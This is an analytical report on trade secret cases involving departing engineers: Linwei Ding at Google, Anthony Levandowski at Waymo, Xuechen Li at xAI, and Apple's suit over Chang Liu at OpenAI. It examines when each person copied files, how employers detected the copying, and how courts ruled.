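Ding pleaded not guilty to all counts. When the trial opened in January 2026, his lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that he might have been a bad employee, but that this was not a crime. She argued that the 105 documents failed every part of the legal definition of a trade secret. She said that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents, and that Google had marked some material "Confidential" that plainly was not, such as an image of a cartoon. She compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the information had no value by itself, because the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on its infrastructure.

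Ding's lawyers also criticised Google's access controls. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that the company's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent. This seems the more serious objection, because it concerns whether Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. It is hard to reconcile with the indictment's claim that Google restricted the trade secrets to people who needed them, but both statements could be true if the 160,000 figure applies mainly to the 1,150 documents that prosecutors did not call trade secrets.

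The puzzle argument is weaker. Prosecutors replied that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer. Zhisuan had only seed funding and could hardly have built anything on Google's scale, but a recipient with its own chips and engineers might have.

In his closing argument, Ding's lead lawyer, Grant Fondo, said that Ding had never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. Even if this is true, it does not rebut the theft charges, which covered copying trade secrets while intending to benefit someone other than their owner and did not require proof that anyone later used them.

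The jury deliberated for three hours on 29 January and convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected his requests for an acquittal on the theft counts and for a new trial. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Law360's case chronology, *USA v. Ding*, records that Chhabria had also rejected a claim earlier that month that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

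### How the gap in time undid the espionage counts

An indictment in March 2024 charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. A superseding indictment in February 2025 replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft.

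Chhabria had doubts about this charge from early on. In June 2025 he refused to dismiss it, and Courthouse News quotes his reasoning that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. But in the same ruling, according to Law360, he called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself.

After the verdict, the timing of the evidence became a problem for the espionage counts. They all covered 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state came from later. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation citing national AI policies. In December he prepared an application to a state talent programme in Shanghai, and an internal Zhisuan memo discussed selling to government agencies. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what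 he did in September or October.

The government answered that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022, so the later evidence revealed an intention he already had. It also relied on the download to his personal computer in December 2023, by which time he was clearly seeking state support. Prosecutors called the uploads and the download different means of committing the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that Ding committed a theft in December. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

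On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two lawyers commenting on the ruling also pointed to the timing and to Ding's ineptitude, in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026).

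Early copying can therefore make an employee's purpose harder to prove in court, as well as causing problems for the employer's security team. Someone who takes files the week before joining a competitor leaves little doubt about the purpose, but Ding collected most of his files before he had settled on a company or its customers.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026).

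Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department has appealed his acquittal on the espionage counts, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Prosecutors can appeal because the judge acquitted him after the jury had returned its verdict.

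On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law. They are Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists those three under MiraclePlus's Chinese name, Qiji Chuangtan. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

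The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft that occurred on or after 5 January 2023. Ding had been uploading files for more than seven months by then, so the sanctions presumably rest on the uploads of early 2023, the download that December, or both. The department's statement differs from the finding of the trial judge, Chhabria, that Ding intended to benefit Zhisuan. That finding does not establish that the company ever used the documents. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's AI progress had anything to do with stolen trade secrets and said it would take unspecified "necessary measures" in response.

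## Copying in the last weeks and days: Levandowski at Waymo and Li at xAI

Ding began copying 19 months before he resigned. Anthony Levandowski, who ran laser-sensor engineering for Google's self-driving car project, made his largest download 47 days before he resigned. Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, allegedly copied the company's files three days before he resigned.

Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document, but no court has decided whether Li stole anything. Most of what is publicly known about Li's conduct comes from xAI, which is suing him.

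### Levandowski's last months at Google

Google began its self-driving car work in about 2009 as Project Chauffeur and made it a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, almost a year after Levandowski left. He had joined Google in 2007, was a founding member of the project, and came to lead its lidar team. A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections, which helps a car map a street and detect pedestrians. Google designed its own lidar instead of buying it, and prosecutors later called this a key difference between the project and its competitors.

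Like Ding, Levandowski allegedly hid business interests from Google. In the spring of 2012 he helped form a lidar company without telling Google, according to the Department of Justice's 2019 indictment, and by 2015 that company was trying to sell its technology to Uber and others. By September 2015 at the latest, he had decided to leave Google and start a self-driving company, which became known as Otto. That autumn he began talking to Uber executives about investing in Otto or buying it.

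According to prosecutors, Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files on 11 December 2015 from a password-protected server called SVN, which held circuit-board drawings and other hardware designs. Three days later he moved them from his Google laptop to his own. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Waymo put the total at nearly 10 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, that would take about 13 minutes to transfer. Prosecutors also say he downloaded at least 20 files from Google's corporate Drive directly to his personal laptop between October 2015 and January 2016.

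Levandowski resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. The dates below come from the indictment, except the date of the alleged laptop reformatting, which comes from Waymo's civil suit.

| Date | Event | Relative to resignation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 or earlier | Decides to leave and start a company | About four months before, or more |
| 19 November 2015 | Earliest download in the charges, a presentation on a laser design | 69 days before |
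| 11 December 2015 | Downloads about 14,000 files from the SVN server | 47 days before |
| 14 December 2015 | Moves those files to his personal laptop | 44 days before |
| 18 December 2015 | Reformats his Google laptop (Waymo's allegation) | 40 days before |
| 4 January 2016 | Downloads four calibration, tuning and testing documents | 23 days before |
| 11 January 2016 | Last download in the charges, an internal planning document | 16 days before |
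| 27 January 2016 | Resigns without notice | 0 |

An exit review that looked back 30 days would have reached 28 December, covering only five of the 33 files in the charges and missing the 14,000-file download by 17 days. A 60-day review would have included that download. Levandowski was leaving to build a company and was recruiting colleagues for it. He resembles the "Ambitious Leader" type in CERT's 2011 study, which is more likely to start early.

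A reviewer who noticed the download would still have had to judge whether it was legitimate. KQED's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged in Uber Self-Driving Theft Case* reports that Levandowski's lawyer, Miles Ehrlich, said his client had downloaded the files as an authorised Google employee and had never taken them to Uber or any other company. The claim about authorisation has some force, because engineers use servers of this kind to copy whole project folders to their own machines. The head of a hardware team might therefore have a good reason to download thousands of design files in a day.

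The transfer to a personal laptop three days later is much harder to explain. Waymo also alleged that he used special software to make the download, and that a week later he installed a new operating system on his Google laptop in an attempt to wipe it. According to KQED's summary of Waymo's account, he then used the laptop for only a few minutes. Wiping a work laptop and then barely using it is unusual, whatever was on it.

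Prosecutors described Project Chauffeur's security mostly as limits on who could log in. Engineers had to email an administrator to get a username and password for the SVN server, and only Google employees could open the corporate Drive. Levandowski had legitimate access to both. In the indictment, prosecutors mentioned no system for monitoring what authorised people downloaded, although Google may have had one that they saw no need to describe.

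### How Waymo found out

ITPro's *Ex-Waymo engineer charged with stealing documents* reports that Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Waymo must have found the download by then, at most about 14 months after the copying and 13 months after Levandowski left.

Waymo said in its complaint that one of its lidar suppliers had recently copied it, apparently by mistake, on an email with drawings of what looked like an Uber circuit board, and that the board bore a "striking resemblance" to its own design. If that email prompted the search of Levandowski's records, the case resembles those in CERT's files where a competing product exposed the insider. But Waymo may already have been suspicious, since Levandowski, a senior engineer, had left abruptly and sold a company to Uber within months.

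Waymo could tell which day the files were downloaded and how many there were, even though Levandowski had allegedly wiped the laptop he used. The evidence most likely came from records on Google's systems, which he could not erase by reinstalling the laptop's operating system, so it had apparently been available all along.

The delay mattered because Uber bought Otto during those 13 months. The two companies signed preliminary terms in February 2016, within about five weeks of Levandowski's resignation, and Uber's board approved the deal in April. The purchase closed in August, and Levandowski became head of Uber's self-driving programme. A review in the week he left could have led to a demand for the files while Otto was still very new. When Waymo did go to court, it was suing a much larger company that had already paid for his work.

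### What Uber's investigators found

Uber learned about some of the material long before Waymo sued. As part of its checks before buying Otto, it hired Stroz Friedberg, a computer forensics firm, to examine devices Levandowski had used and to interview him. The firm finished its report on 5 August 2016, shortly before the purchase closed.

Waymo spent months in court trying to get the report. Uber argued that it was a confidential communication with its lawyers, and when Uber lost, Levandowski continued to make the same argument alone until an appeals court ordered the report handed over. It became public in 2017, shortly before the date then set for the civil trial.

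Stroz Friedberg found that, five months before the report, Levandowski had possessed and destroyed "highly confidential Google proprietary information", including source code, design files and engineering documents. Transport Topics' *Waymo Engineer Left Trail of Deleted Files En Route to Uber* reports that he told the investigators he had held several disks containing Google material and had discussed with Uber's top executives what to do about them. Cameron Poetzscher, Uber's head of corporate development, urged him to preserve the disks. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, told him to "do what he needed to do".

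Levandowski said he had then taken the disks to a shredding business in Oakland, paid in cash and left without a receipt. Nobody there remembered him, but an investigator obtained a copy of a receipt for the destruction of five disks. Its signature was illegible, and it was dated a few days after the visit he described. The receipt supports the claim that someone destroyed five disks at about that time, but it does not show what was on them or whether Levandowski had copied them first.

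The investigators also doubted that Levandowski had told them everything. He seemed surprised at how much Google material was on his personal laptop, and surprised to discover that he had synchronised his work email to it in 2014, but they wrote that it was "difficult to believe" he had not known how much he had kept. On the day of his interview, he had tried to empty his computer's trash folder, which was already empty.

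An employee can set up email synchronisation once, for convenience, and then accumulate years of company correspondence at home without deliberately copying it. An exit review that searched only for unusual transfers in the last month could easily miss synchronisation set up two years earlier.

In a statement reproduced in Axios' *The due diligence report at center of Waymo-Uber case*, Waymo also concluded from the report that Levandowski had used his phone to take thousands of covert photographs of screens showing confidential files. "Covert" is the word of Waymo, a party to the lawsuit. If this description is right, the photographs are a real example of a channel that data loss prevention software doesn't cover.

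Stroz Friedberg found no evidence that Levandowski had transferred any of the data to Otto "or other third parties". Uber could fairly rely on that finding, but it was limited because examiners can search only devices that still exist, and Levandowski had destroyed some of his storage by August 2016. It is also unclear whether the disks held the files from the December download or different Google material.

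### Uber's position and the end of the cases

Uber said it had hired the investigators to keep Google's material out, and that they had succeeded. Its spokesman said Waymo had spent 60 hours inspecting Uber's facilities, source code, documents and computers without finding any Google material. He predicted the jury would see that "Google's trade secrets are not and never were at Uber".

Uber's board voted for buying Levandowski's company in April 2016, four months before Stroz Friedberg reported the results of its checks. A Waymo lawyer told the judge that Bill Gurley, a board member at the time, was "very angry" when he later read the report, because Kalanick had assured the board that Levandowski and his company were "clean". Uber's lawyers replied that Gurley was biased because his investment firm was suing Kalanick. Members of Uber's legal team received the report before the purchase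 was announced, and Uber still went ahead.

None of this proves that Uber used the files. Waymo argued that Uber had done in months what took Google nine years. But Uber had hired the leader of Google's lidar team and some of his colleagues, who could probably have saved a newcomer years of work without opening any stolen files. Waymo's claim about the circuit board was more specific, and a jury might have had to decide it.

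Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares valued at about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its self-driving technology. The jury never decided whether any of Waymo's secrets had reached Uber's products.

Levandowski was not a defendant in that suit. He refused to answer Waymo's questions, hand over documents or testify at the trial, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber Engineer Levandowski Charged by U.S. in Waymo Case* (2019). Uber demoted and then fired him during the litigation.

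In August 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or attempting to steal trade secrets, one for each file. One of his lawyers said outside the courthouse that he "didn't steal anything from anyone" and that the civil case had already discredited the claims. The civil case had in fact settled before anyone ruled on them.

In March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to a single count, and prosecutors dropped the rest. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that he had admitted downloading at least 20 files from Google Drive and intending to use them for his own benefit. The count concerned the planning document he took on 11 January 2016, 16 days before he resigned, rather than the 14,000 files that made the case famous. The document tracked the project's goals and progress week by week.

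The judge sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison in August 2020 but postponed the start because of the pandemic. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

### Li's last week at xAI

xAI's case against Li covers a much shorter period. He joined the company in February 2024, when it had only about 20 engineers, and helped develop and train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes him as having access to components across the company's entire technology stack. That is unusually broad access for one person, though fairly natural for an early employee of a small company.

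In the summer of 2025 xAI arranged for Li to sell more than $4.7 million of his shares and then, at his request, another $2.2 million. The company says it agreed to the second sale because it valued him and wanted him to stay. He received the cash, about $7 million in total, on 23 and 25 July.

xAI alleges that on 25 July Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide this. The company did not state how many files he took or how large they were. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) quotes the accusation that he stole the "entire code base".

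An entire code base can be small enough to copy very quickly, though that phrase suggests an enormous quantity. Five million lines at 40 bytes a line would come to 200 megabytes uncompressed and would take 16 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second.

Li resigned on 28 July, and his last day was 1 August. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

xAI and OpenAI disagree about when Li accepted the job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he accepted before he resigned. OpenAI (2025), answering a separate suit that xAI brought against it, stated that it sent Li an offer on 28 July and that he had accepted by 1 August. If so, he had no formal offer on the day he allegedly copied the files, although OpenAI had been recruiting him that month and its recruiter had sent him a link to information about benefits and pay on 24 July.

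Each company has an interest in its own version, since copying after accepting an offer looks more like copying for OpenAI. OpenAI's date for the offer is probably safer to use, because OpenAI sent the offer, included some of the recruiter's emails in its filing, and could easily be caught giving a false date. The disagreement matters little to an employer trying to detect such copying, because the employer is unlikely to know about the job search either way.

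The share sales would be a poor warning sign, though they might look like one in hindsight. xAI arranged both sales itself, and other employees who sold shares presumably had no plans to resign.

### The signed statement and the log review

On his last day Li signed a termination certificate stating that he had searched diligently for xAI's documents, returned them all and complied with his confidentiality agreement. He promised that if he had put confidential information on a personal computer or server, he would give xAI a copy and delete the original. He also agreed to let the company check his systems, on reasonable request, to verify the deletion.

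xAI could have made that request the same day. According to its complaint, it instead relied on the certificate, partly because Li was one of its earliest employees, and let him leave "without any further investigation into his conduct". The company had a legal reason to put it this way. It is suing Li for fraud as well as theft, and has to show that it reasonably believed his false statements. But in making that argument xAI also conceded that it had carried out no exit review before he left.

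A review would not have needed to go back far, because Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned and seven days before he signed the certificate. He allegedly disguised them, so a reviewer might not have recognised them immediately, but an engineer's upload to a personal account shortly before leaving for a competitor would have been a good place to start.

On 11 August xAI found the transfer during a routine review of logs from software "designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration". The software had evidently not blocked the upload. The complaint mentions no earlier alert, so it is unclear whether the software missed the upload at first or logged it but nobody read the log for 17 days. The log survived even though Li had allegedly deleted records from his own machine, which is a strong reason to keep such logs where employees cannot reach them.

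xAI emailed Li a demand for the data that same day. It alleges that after receiving the letter he changed the password to the account that held the files. Ding, too, moved his files after Google had questioned him. An employer that confronts someone about a copy also warns them, and it usually can't lock an account that belongs to them.

xAI had few good alternatives. It could have gone to court before contacting Li, but that would have meant asking a judge for urgent measures against someone who might have returned everything when asked. It chose to negotiate, and sued on 28 August, 17 days after the discovery.

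### The alleged admission

Li met company representatives on 14 and 15 August at the offices of xAI's law firm, with his criminal defence lawyer present. xAI alleges that he admitted, both in these meetings and in a handwritten statement he gave the company, to intentionally taking its files and concealing what he had done. xAI describes the facts as "beyond dispute".

xAI's allegations against Li are in dispute. *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Li had denied wrongdoing. That denial can be consistent with the admission xAI describes, because someone may admit to copying files and still deny that they were trade secrets or that he meant to use them. Ding's lawyers defended him in much this way. The exact wording of Li's handwritten statement could therefore matter a great deal, but xAI's complaint paraphrases it without quoting it. Until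 a court has considered the document, it is best described as an admission that xAI says Li made.

For a few days the negotiations seemed to be working. Li let xAI hold two of his laptops and his phone as a sign of good faith, but it could not yet examine their contents. On 18 August, the day before he was due to start at OpenAI, he signed an agreement that let a forensic expert copy his devices and accounts and allowed xAI to delete any confidential information it found.

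xAI alleges that the passwords he supplied did not include the one that mattered most, for the account to which he had uploaded the files. Its examination of his devices also turned up other accounts that he had not disclosed, some of which contained xAI material. When xAI raised this, his lawyer replied that he did not remember the accounts or the password, which he had allegedly changed seven days before. People do forget new passwords, but the explanation would be more convincing if it had concerned a less important account.

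### The restraining order and the state of the case

Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. Its terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which is an actual order despite the word "Proposed" in its title.

Lin gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for a forensic examination of up to 14 days. He had to list everywhere he had stored xAI's confidential information, provide his passwords, and help xAI reset any he had forgotten. Lin limited these demands to accounts and devices he had created or used since joining xAI. He could buy new devices and open new accounts as long as he moved nothing to them from the old ones.

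The order also barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their employees, suppliers or customers, until xAI, which was suing him, confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. This was a severe restriction for someone whose profession is training AI models.

Lin wrote that the evidence met the legal standard for a temporary order, which is much lower than the standard for finding that Li stole anything. Li's lawyer had conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue the order. Lin set a further hearing for 7 October, when the order would expire unless she or the parties extended it.

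Li's lawyer objected that parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law headlined its story "Criminal Probe" and reported the lawyer's concern about "a potential criminal case" and a reference to seized electronics. An investigation is not a charge, and innocent people can also invoke the right against self-incrimination. Lin gave Li a day to identify the parts he refused to comply with, and asked both sides for written arguments on whether she should enforce them anyway. The bans on using the files and working for a competitor did not appear to her to raise the problem.

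Waymo had faced a similar difficulty when Levandowski refused to testify. A company that wants its files back needs the former employee to reveal where they are, but a former employee who might be prosecuted has good reason to stay silent.

OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there. OpenAI says it did not ask him to take any code, and that he did not transfer any to the company or tell it he had any. In June 2026, Judge Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time, without allowing xAI to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

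In an earlier ruling in that suit, in February 2026, Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She did not name Li or anyone else in that sentence, and she was assessing xAI's allegations without deciding whether they were true. xAI's case against Li himself was still active in June 2026.

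Li may also be able to challenge xAI's own security. xAI says that it trains its staff in handling data, checks their backgrounds, encrypts their devices and follows recognised security standards. OpenAI disputes this, alleging that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on their own phones for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to former employees who had tried to leave the chats. OpenAI made these claims while defending itself against xAI, so they need the same caution as xAI's claims about Li. If true, they could weaken xAI's argument that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

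### Comparing the two cases

The table shows how long before giving notice each man copied the material, how much notice he gave, and how long his employer took to find out. The figures for Li are based on xAI's allegations.

| Measurement | Levandowski | Li |
|---|---|---|
| From copying to notice | 47 days for the main download; 16 days for the last file in the charges | 3 days |
| Length of notice | None | 4 days |
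| From copying to discovery | At most about 14 months | 17 days |

Li's case fits the popular 30-day rule well, but Levandowski's fits it only if one counts his last downloads, in January. He had already taken nearly all of the material by then.

In both cases, the copying described in court papers took place before the employer knew that the person was leaving, so closing accounts at the moment of resignation would not have prevented it. For the same reason, Google lost little protection against further downloads when Levandowski left without notice. It did lose the chance to search his records and question him while he was still an employee. xAI had four days to do this with Li and, by its own account, did not use them.

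The most striking difference is how long each company took to discover the copying, but there are only two cases, and Waymo's 14 months is an upper limit. xAI had software that logged the transfer and someone who reviewed the logs, so it did not have to wait for a suspicious product to appear. It found the copy eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. Waymo sued after Levandowski had been working for Uber for months.

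xAI found the copy quickly, but on 2 September, 22 days after the log review, it was still asking a judge to help it get into the account.

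## Copying on the last day and after it: the Apple and OpenAI litigation

Ding, Levandowski and Li were all still employed when they took files, or allegedly took them. Apple accuses Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer who now works at OpenAI, of downloading its files for several weeks after he left Apple. The lawsuit has produced an unusually detailed public account of residual access, though almost all the detail comes from two companies that are suing each other.

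On 10 July 2026 Apple sued Liu, OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan, and io Products, the device start-up that Tan co-founded and OpenAI later bought. (Apple has a separate case against a different Liu, an engineer who left for Snap.) The disputed files concern circuit boards, batteries and metal finishes for consumer devices, not AI models. OpenAI also says that one of its employees sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. No court has decided whether any of these accusations is true.

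### Liu's last day and the weeks after it

According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), Liu's last day was 22 January 2026, after eight years as an electrical engineer. Around that date Apple tried to schedule an exit interview, confirm that he had returned his devices and get him to sign a reminder of his confidentiality obligations. The complaint alleges that he didn't respond and that he kept at least one Apple laptop. Within hours of leaving, it says, he told a colleague, "I still have another computer".

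The colleague was Alyssa Peng, who stayed at Apple until 16 April and then joined OpenAI too. Apple has not sued her, but much of its case rests on messages between her and Liu that it found on company laptops.

On or around 9 February, 18 days after leaving, Liu allegedly tried to open Apple's network storage, a cloud repository of engineering files, and found that he still had access. He wrote "LOL" to Peng and called it "so funny". Apple says he then downloaded dozens of files, many marked confidential, over several weeks while designing hardware for OpenAI. They included a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards, and a compilation of technical files more than a thousand pages long.

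Apple says it ended Liu's access as soon as it learned of the problem, but its complaint omits the date, so it is unclear how long Liu had access after leaving. The access lasted at least 18 days before Liu noticed it, and "several weeks" of downloads would extend it into late February or March. The date would also show how quickly Apple's monitoring worked. A few dozen files over several weeks might have been too few to trigger an alarm set to catch bulk downloads.

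### Three routes to the files

Apple describes an authentication fault, a laptop that Liu kept, and help from someone who still worked there. An employer would need a different measure to prevent each of these.

Apple says it disables network storage access when an employee leaves, and that this failed for Liu because of a rare and previously unknown authentication bug, which it has since fixed. Its server logs indicate that the bug affected a few other users, none of whom appears to have taken anything. OpenAI contends that former Apple employees commonly keep access because Apple manages departures badly. Neither company has published figures on how often this happens. They may also be describing different kinds of access, since a former employee could keep access through a shared document or a personal account without any bug in the storage system.

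The dispute over the bug matters legally because a company must take reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets, and OpenAI has argued that Apple's protection was inadequate. AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026), for which the site consulted an attorney, predicts that this argument probably won't go well for OpenAI. A single unknown bug would be fairly weak support for the argument, though a widespread failure to close accounts would strengthen it.

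At the end of August, seven months after Liu left, Apple complained that OpenAI had "only recently" handed over an Apple MacBook he had been using since leaving, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). The laptop had previously authenticated to Apple's network.

The laptop and the bug may be connected. Apple faults Liu for failing to delete "the program that allowed the access", so the bug apparently depended on software installed on a machine. The complaint doesn't identify the machine, but if it was the laptop Liu kept, Apple might have closed both routes by collecting it on 22 January.

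Apple alleges that Peng helped Liu by letting him use her work computer, which was logged in to Apple's network, and by sending him news of confidential projects, vendor choices and engineering details for months. Apple also alleges that he coached her on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team" and asked her to move their conversations to LINE, a private messaging app. Closing all of Liu's accounts would not have prevented any of this, because Peng was entitled to open the files. Her access remained a route to Apple's information for 84 days after he left, until she also resigned.

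### The messages OpenAI published

In July, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's first response, that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". OpenAI responded more fully on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which reproduces messages between Liu and his former Apple colleagues from 22 January to 5 March.

On the afternoon of Liu's last day, a colleague began copying his work files onto a 64-gigabyte drive so that the team could keep them. The copying was still unfinished the next morning. The colleague planned to complete it before pressing what they called "the sad button" in Workday, a personnel system, presumably to record Liu's departure. At about 11:30 a.m. Pacific time on 23 January, an odd notification made the colleague nervous, and they decided to press the button before the copying had finished.

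With Liu's agreement, his personal iCloud account stayed signed in until 30 January on a laptop the colleague had. But he asked the colleague to sign out of his messages, because material from his new employer might appear there. Apple staff kept asking Liu technical questions, and on 5 March he told them which team folder to search and whom to contact. One person on that thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

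These messages are good evidence that the exit was informal, and that some of Liu's colleagues still treated him as part of the team six weeks later. They also make it more plausible that he sometimes handled Apple information because people at Apple wanted him to. But nobody asks him to download anything from the network storage in any of the published messages. On 5 March he told colleagues where to look, which he could have done from memory. The messages also don't explain what he allegedly wrote to Peng on 9 February, and OpenAI chose which messages to publish.

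The delay in Workday does not explain the residual access well, because it lasted less than a day and Liu allegedly opened the storage 17 days after the colleague decided to press the button.

| Date | Event | Days after leaving | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | Last day; Liu says he has "another computer" | 0 | Apple |
| 23 January | Colleague decides to complete the Workday step | 1 | OpenAI |
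| 30 January | Colleague signs out of Liu's iCloud account | 8 | OpenAI |
| 9 February | Liu finds that network storage still opens | 18 | Apple |
| 23 February | Apple's lawyer writes to OpenAI | 32 | Both |
| 5 March | Liu answers another question from Apple staff | 42 | OpenAI |
| 16 April | Peng leaves Apple for OpenAI | 84 | Apple |
| 10 July | Apple sues | 169 | Both |

The companies also disagree about the February letter. Apple says in its complaint that OpenAI never replied to it. OpenAI says Apple's outside lawyer confused two surnames and emailed the wrong person, but the emails OpenAI published only partly support this account. The lawyer emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, twice on 23 February. He later explained that only the second email, which thanked Chang for a phone call that never happened, was meant for a former Apple employee named Wang. The first had the subject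 line "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information".

Chang was suspicious and asked Apple's in-house lawyers whether the man represented them. They confirmed that he did and referred further questions to his firm. OpenAI says it then heard nothing for five months, and that Apple never raised the lawsuit's specific claims before suing. But OpenAI had received a general warning two weeks after Liu allegedly found the open storage, when he may still have been downloading files.

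### Work files in personal accounts

On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims arguing that Apple's practices "trap" people who leave. It alleges that Apple encourages staff to work on personal Apple devices and accounts, then prevents them from properly separating work and personal files when they resign. Hines (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*, notes that the alleged practices include mixing work files with personal iCloud accounts, which Apple denies encouraging. If OpenAI is right, a person could leave with confidential files without copying anything on the last day, much as Levandowski had synchronised his work email to a personal laptop years earlier.

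OpenAI also alleges that Apple keeps using its access to former employees' devices and accounts after they leave, and that Apple built its case by monitoring Liu's personal messages without authorisation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple says its evidence comes from its own devices and systems. Both statements could be accurate, because personal messages can sync to a work laptop. Liu asked his colleague to sign out of his messages, which shows he knew this could happen.

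Apple replies that the case is about deliberate theft and use, "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". That distinction seems fair for Liu, at least, because a badly run exit might explain why the storage still opened, but not why files were downloaded from it.

### The departure checklist

Apple alleges that Tan kept or obtained an internal document, marked "Need to Know", on how its managers should handle departures, including security checks. He and his OpenAI colleagues allegedly shared it with recruits who had not yet given notice. OpenAI staff called it "a checklist that Tang put together", but Apple says it is plainly an Apple document. OpenAI did not mention the document in its August statement, but said Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

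OpenAI also allegedly told recruits not to name their next employer and explained how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple removes someone immediately instead of letting them work the usual two weeks. It allegedly told them they would not sign anything at the exit interview, and asked them to report "asap" if Apple wanted a signature.

Some of this is ordinary, since many people keep a new job private until they start it, and a new employer has good reason to see a document before its recruit signs it. Access to the checklist would be more of a problem, because someone who knows which checks Apple runs, and when, can copy files earlier or use a channel that nobody examines. The advice about the next employer would also weaken any policy of cutting access early only for people joining a competitor, since Apple would have to rely on leavers to say where they were going.

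Apple alleges that OpenAI helped recruits keep their two weeks of access, but it also lists failing to give two weeks' notice among the ways leavers evaded security. These tactics conflict, because someone who leaves without notice gives up the access that secrecy about the new job would have preserved. Different people may have chosen different tactics, and leaving abruptly does reduce the time for an exit review. But a mixture of the two is weaker evidence of coordinated coaching than either behaviour would be alone.

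The scale of the hiring is little proof of theft, because California law allows a company to hire hundreds of a competitor's employees, as the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley pointed out in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He thought OpenAI would have a problem if the people it hired had taken confidential documents and it was using those documents.

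### Tan and the other leavers

The July complaint accused Tan of emailing himself information about Apple's suppliers in the months before he left. According to *Apple Says OpenAI Hardware Chief Cloned His Work Mac Before Leaving* (Levytam, 2026), Apple has since alleged that he cloned his work computer onto his own MacBook Air, taking tens of thousands of confidential files, and later drew on some of them in his hardware work. Tan had left Apple by the time he co-founded io in 2024, so the alleged copying would have taken place at least 23 months before Levytam's report of 1 December 2026.

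People often copy everything on an old computer to a new one, and doing that with a work computer would transfer a lot of company material along with personal files. That could explain why Tan had the files, but not the use that Apple alleges. Tan had already denied the July complaint's accusations.

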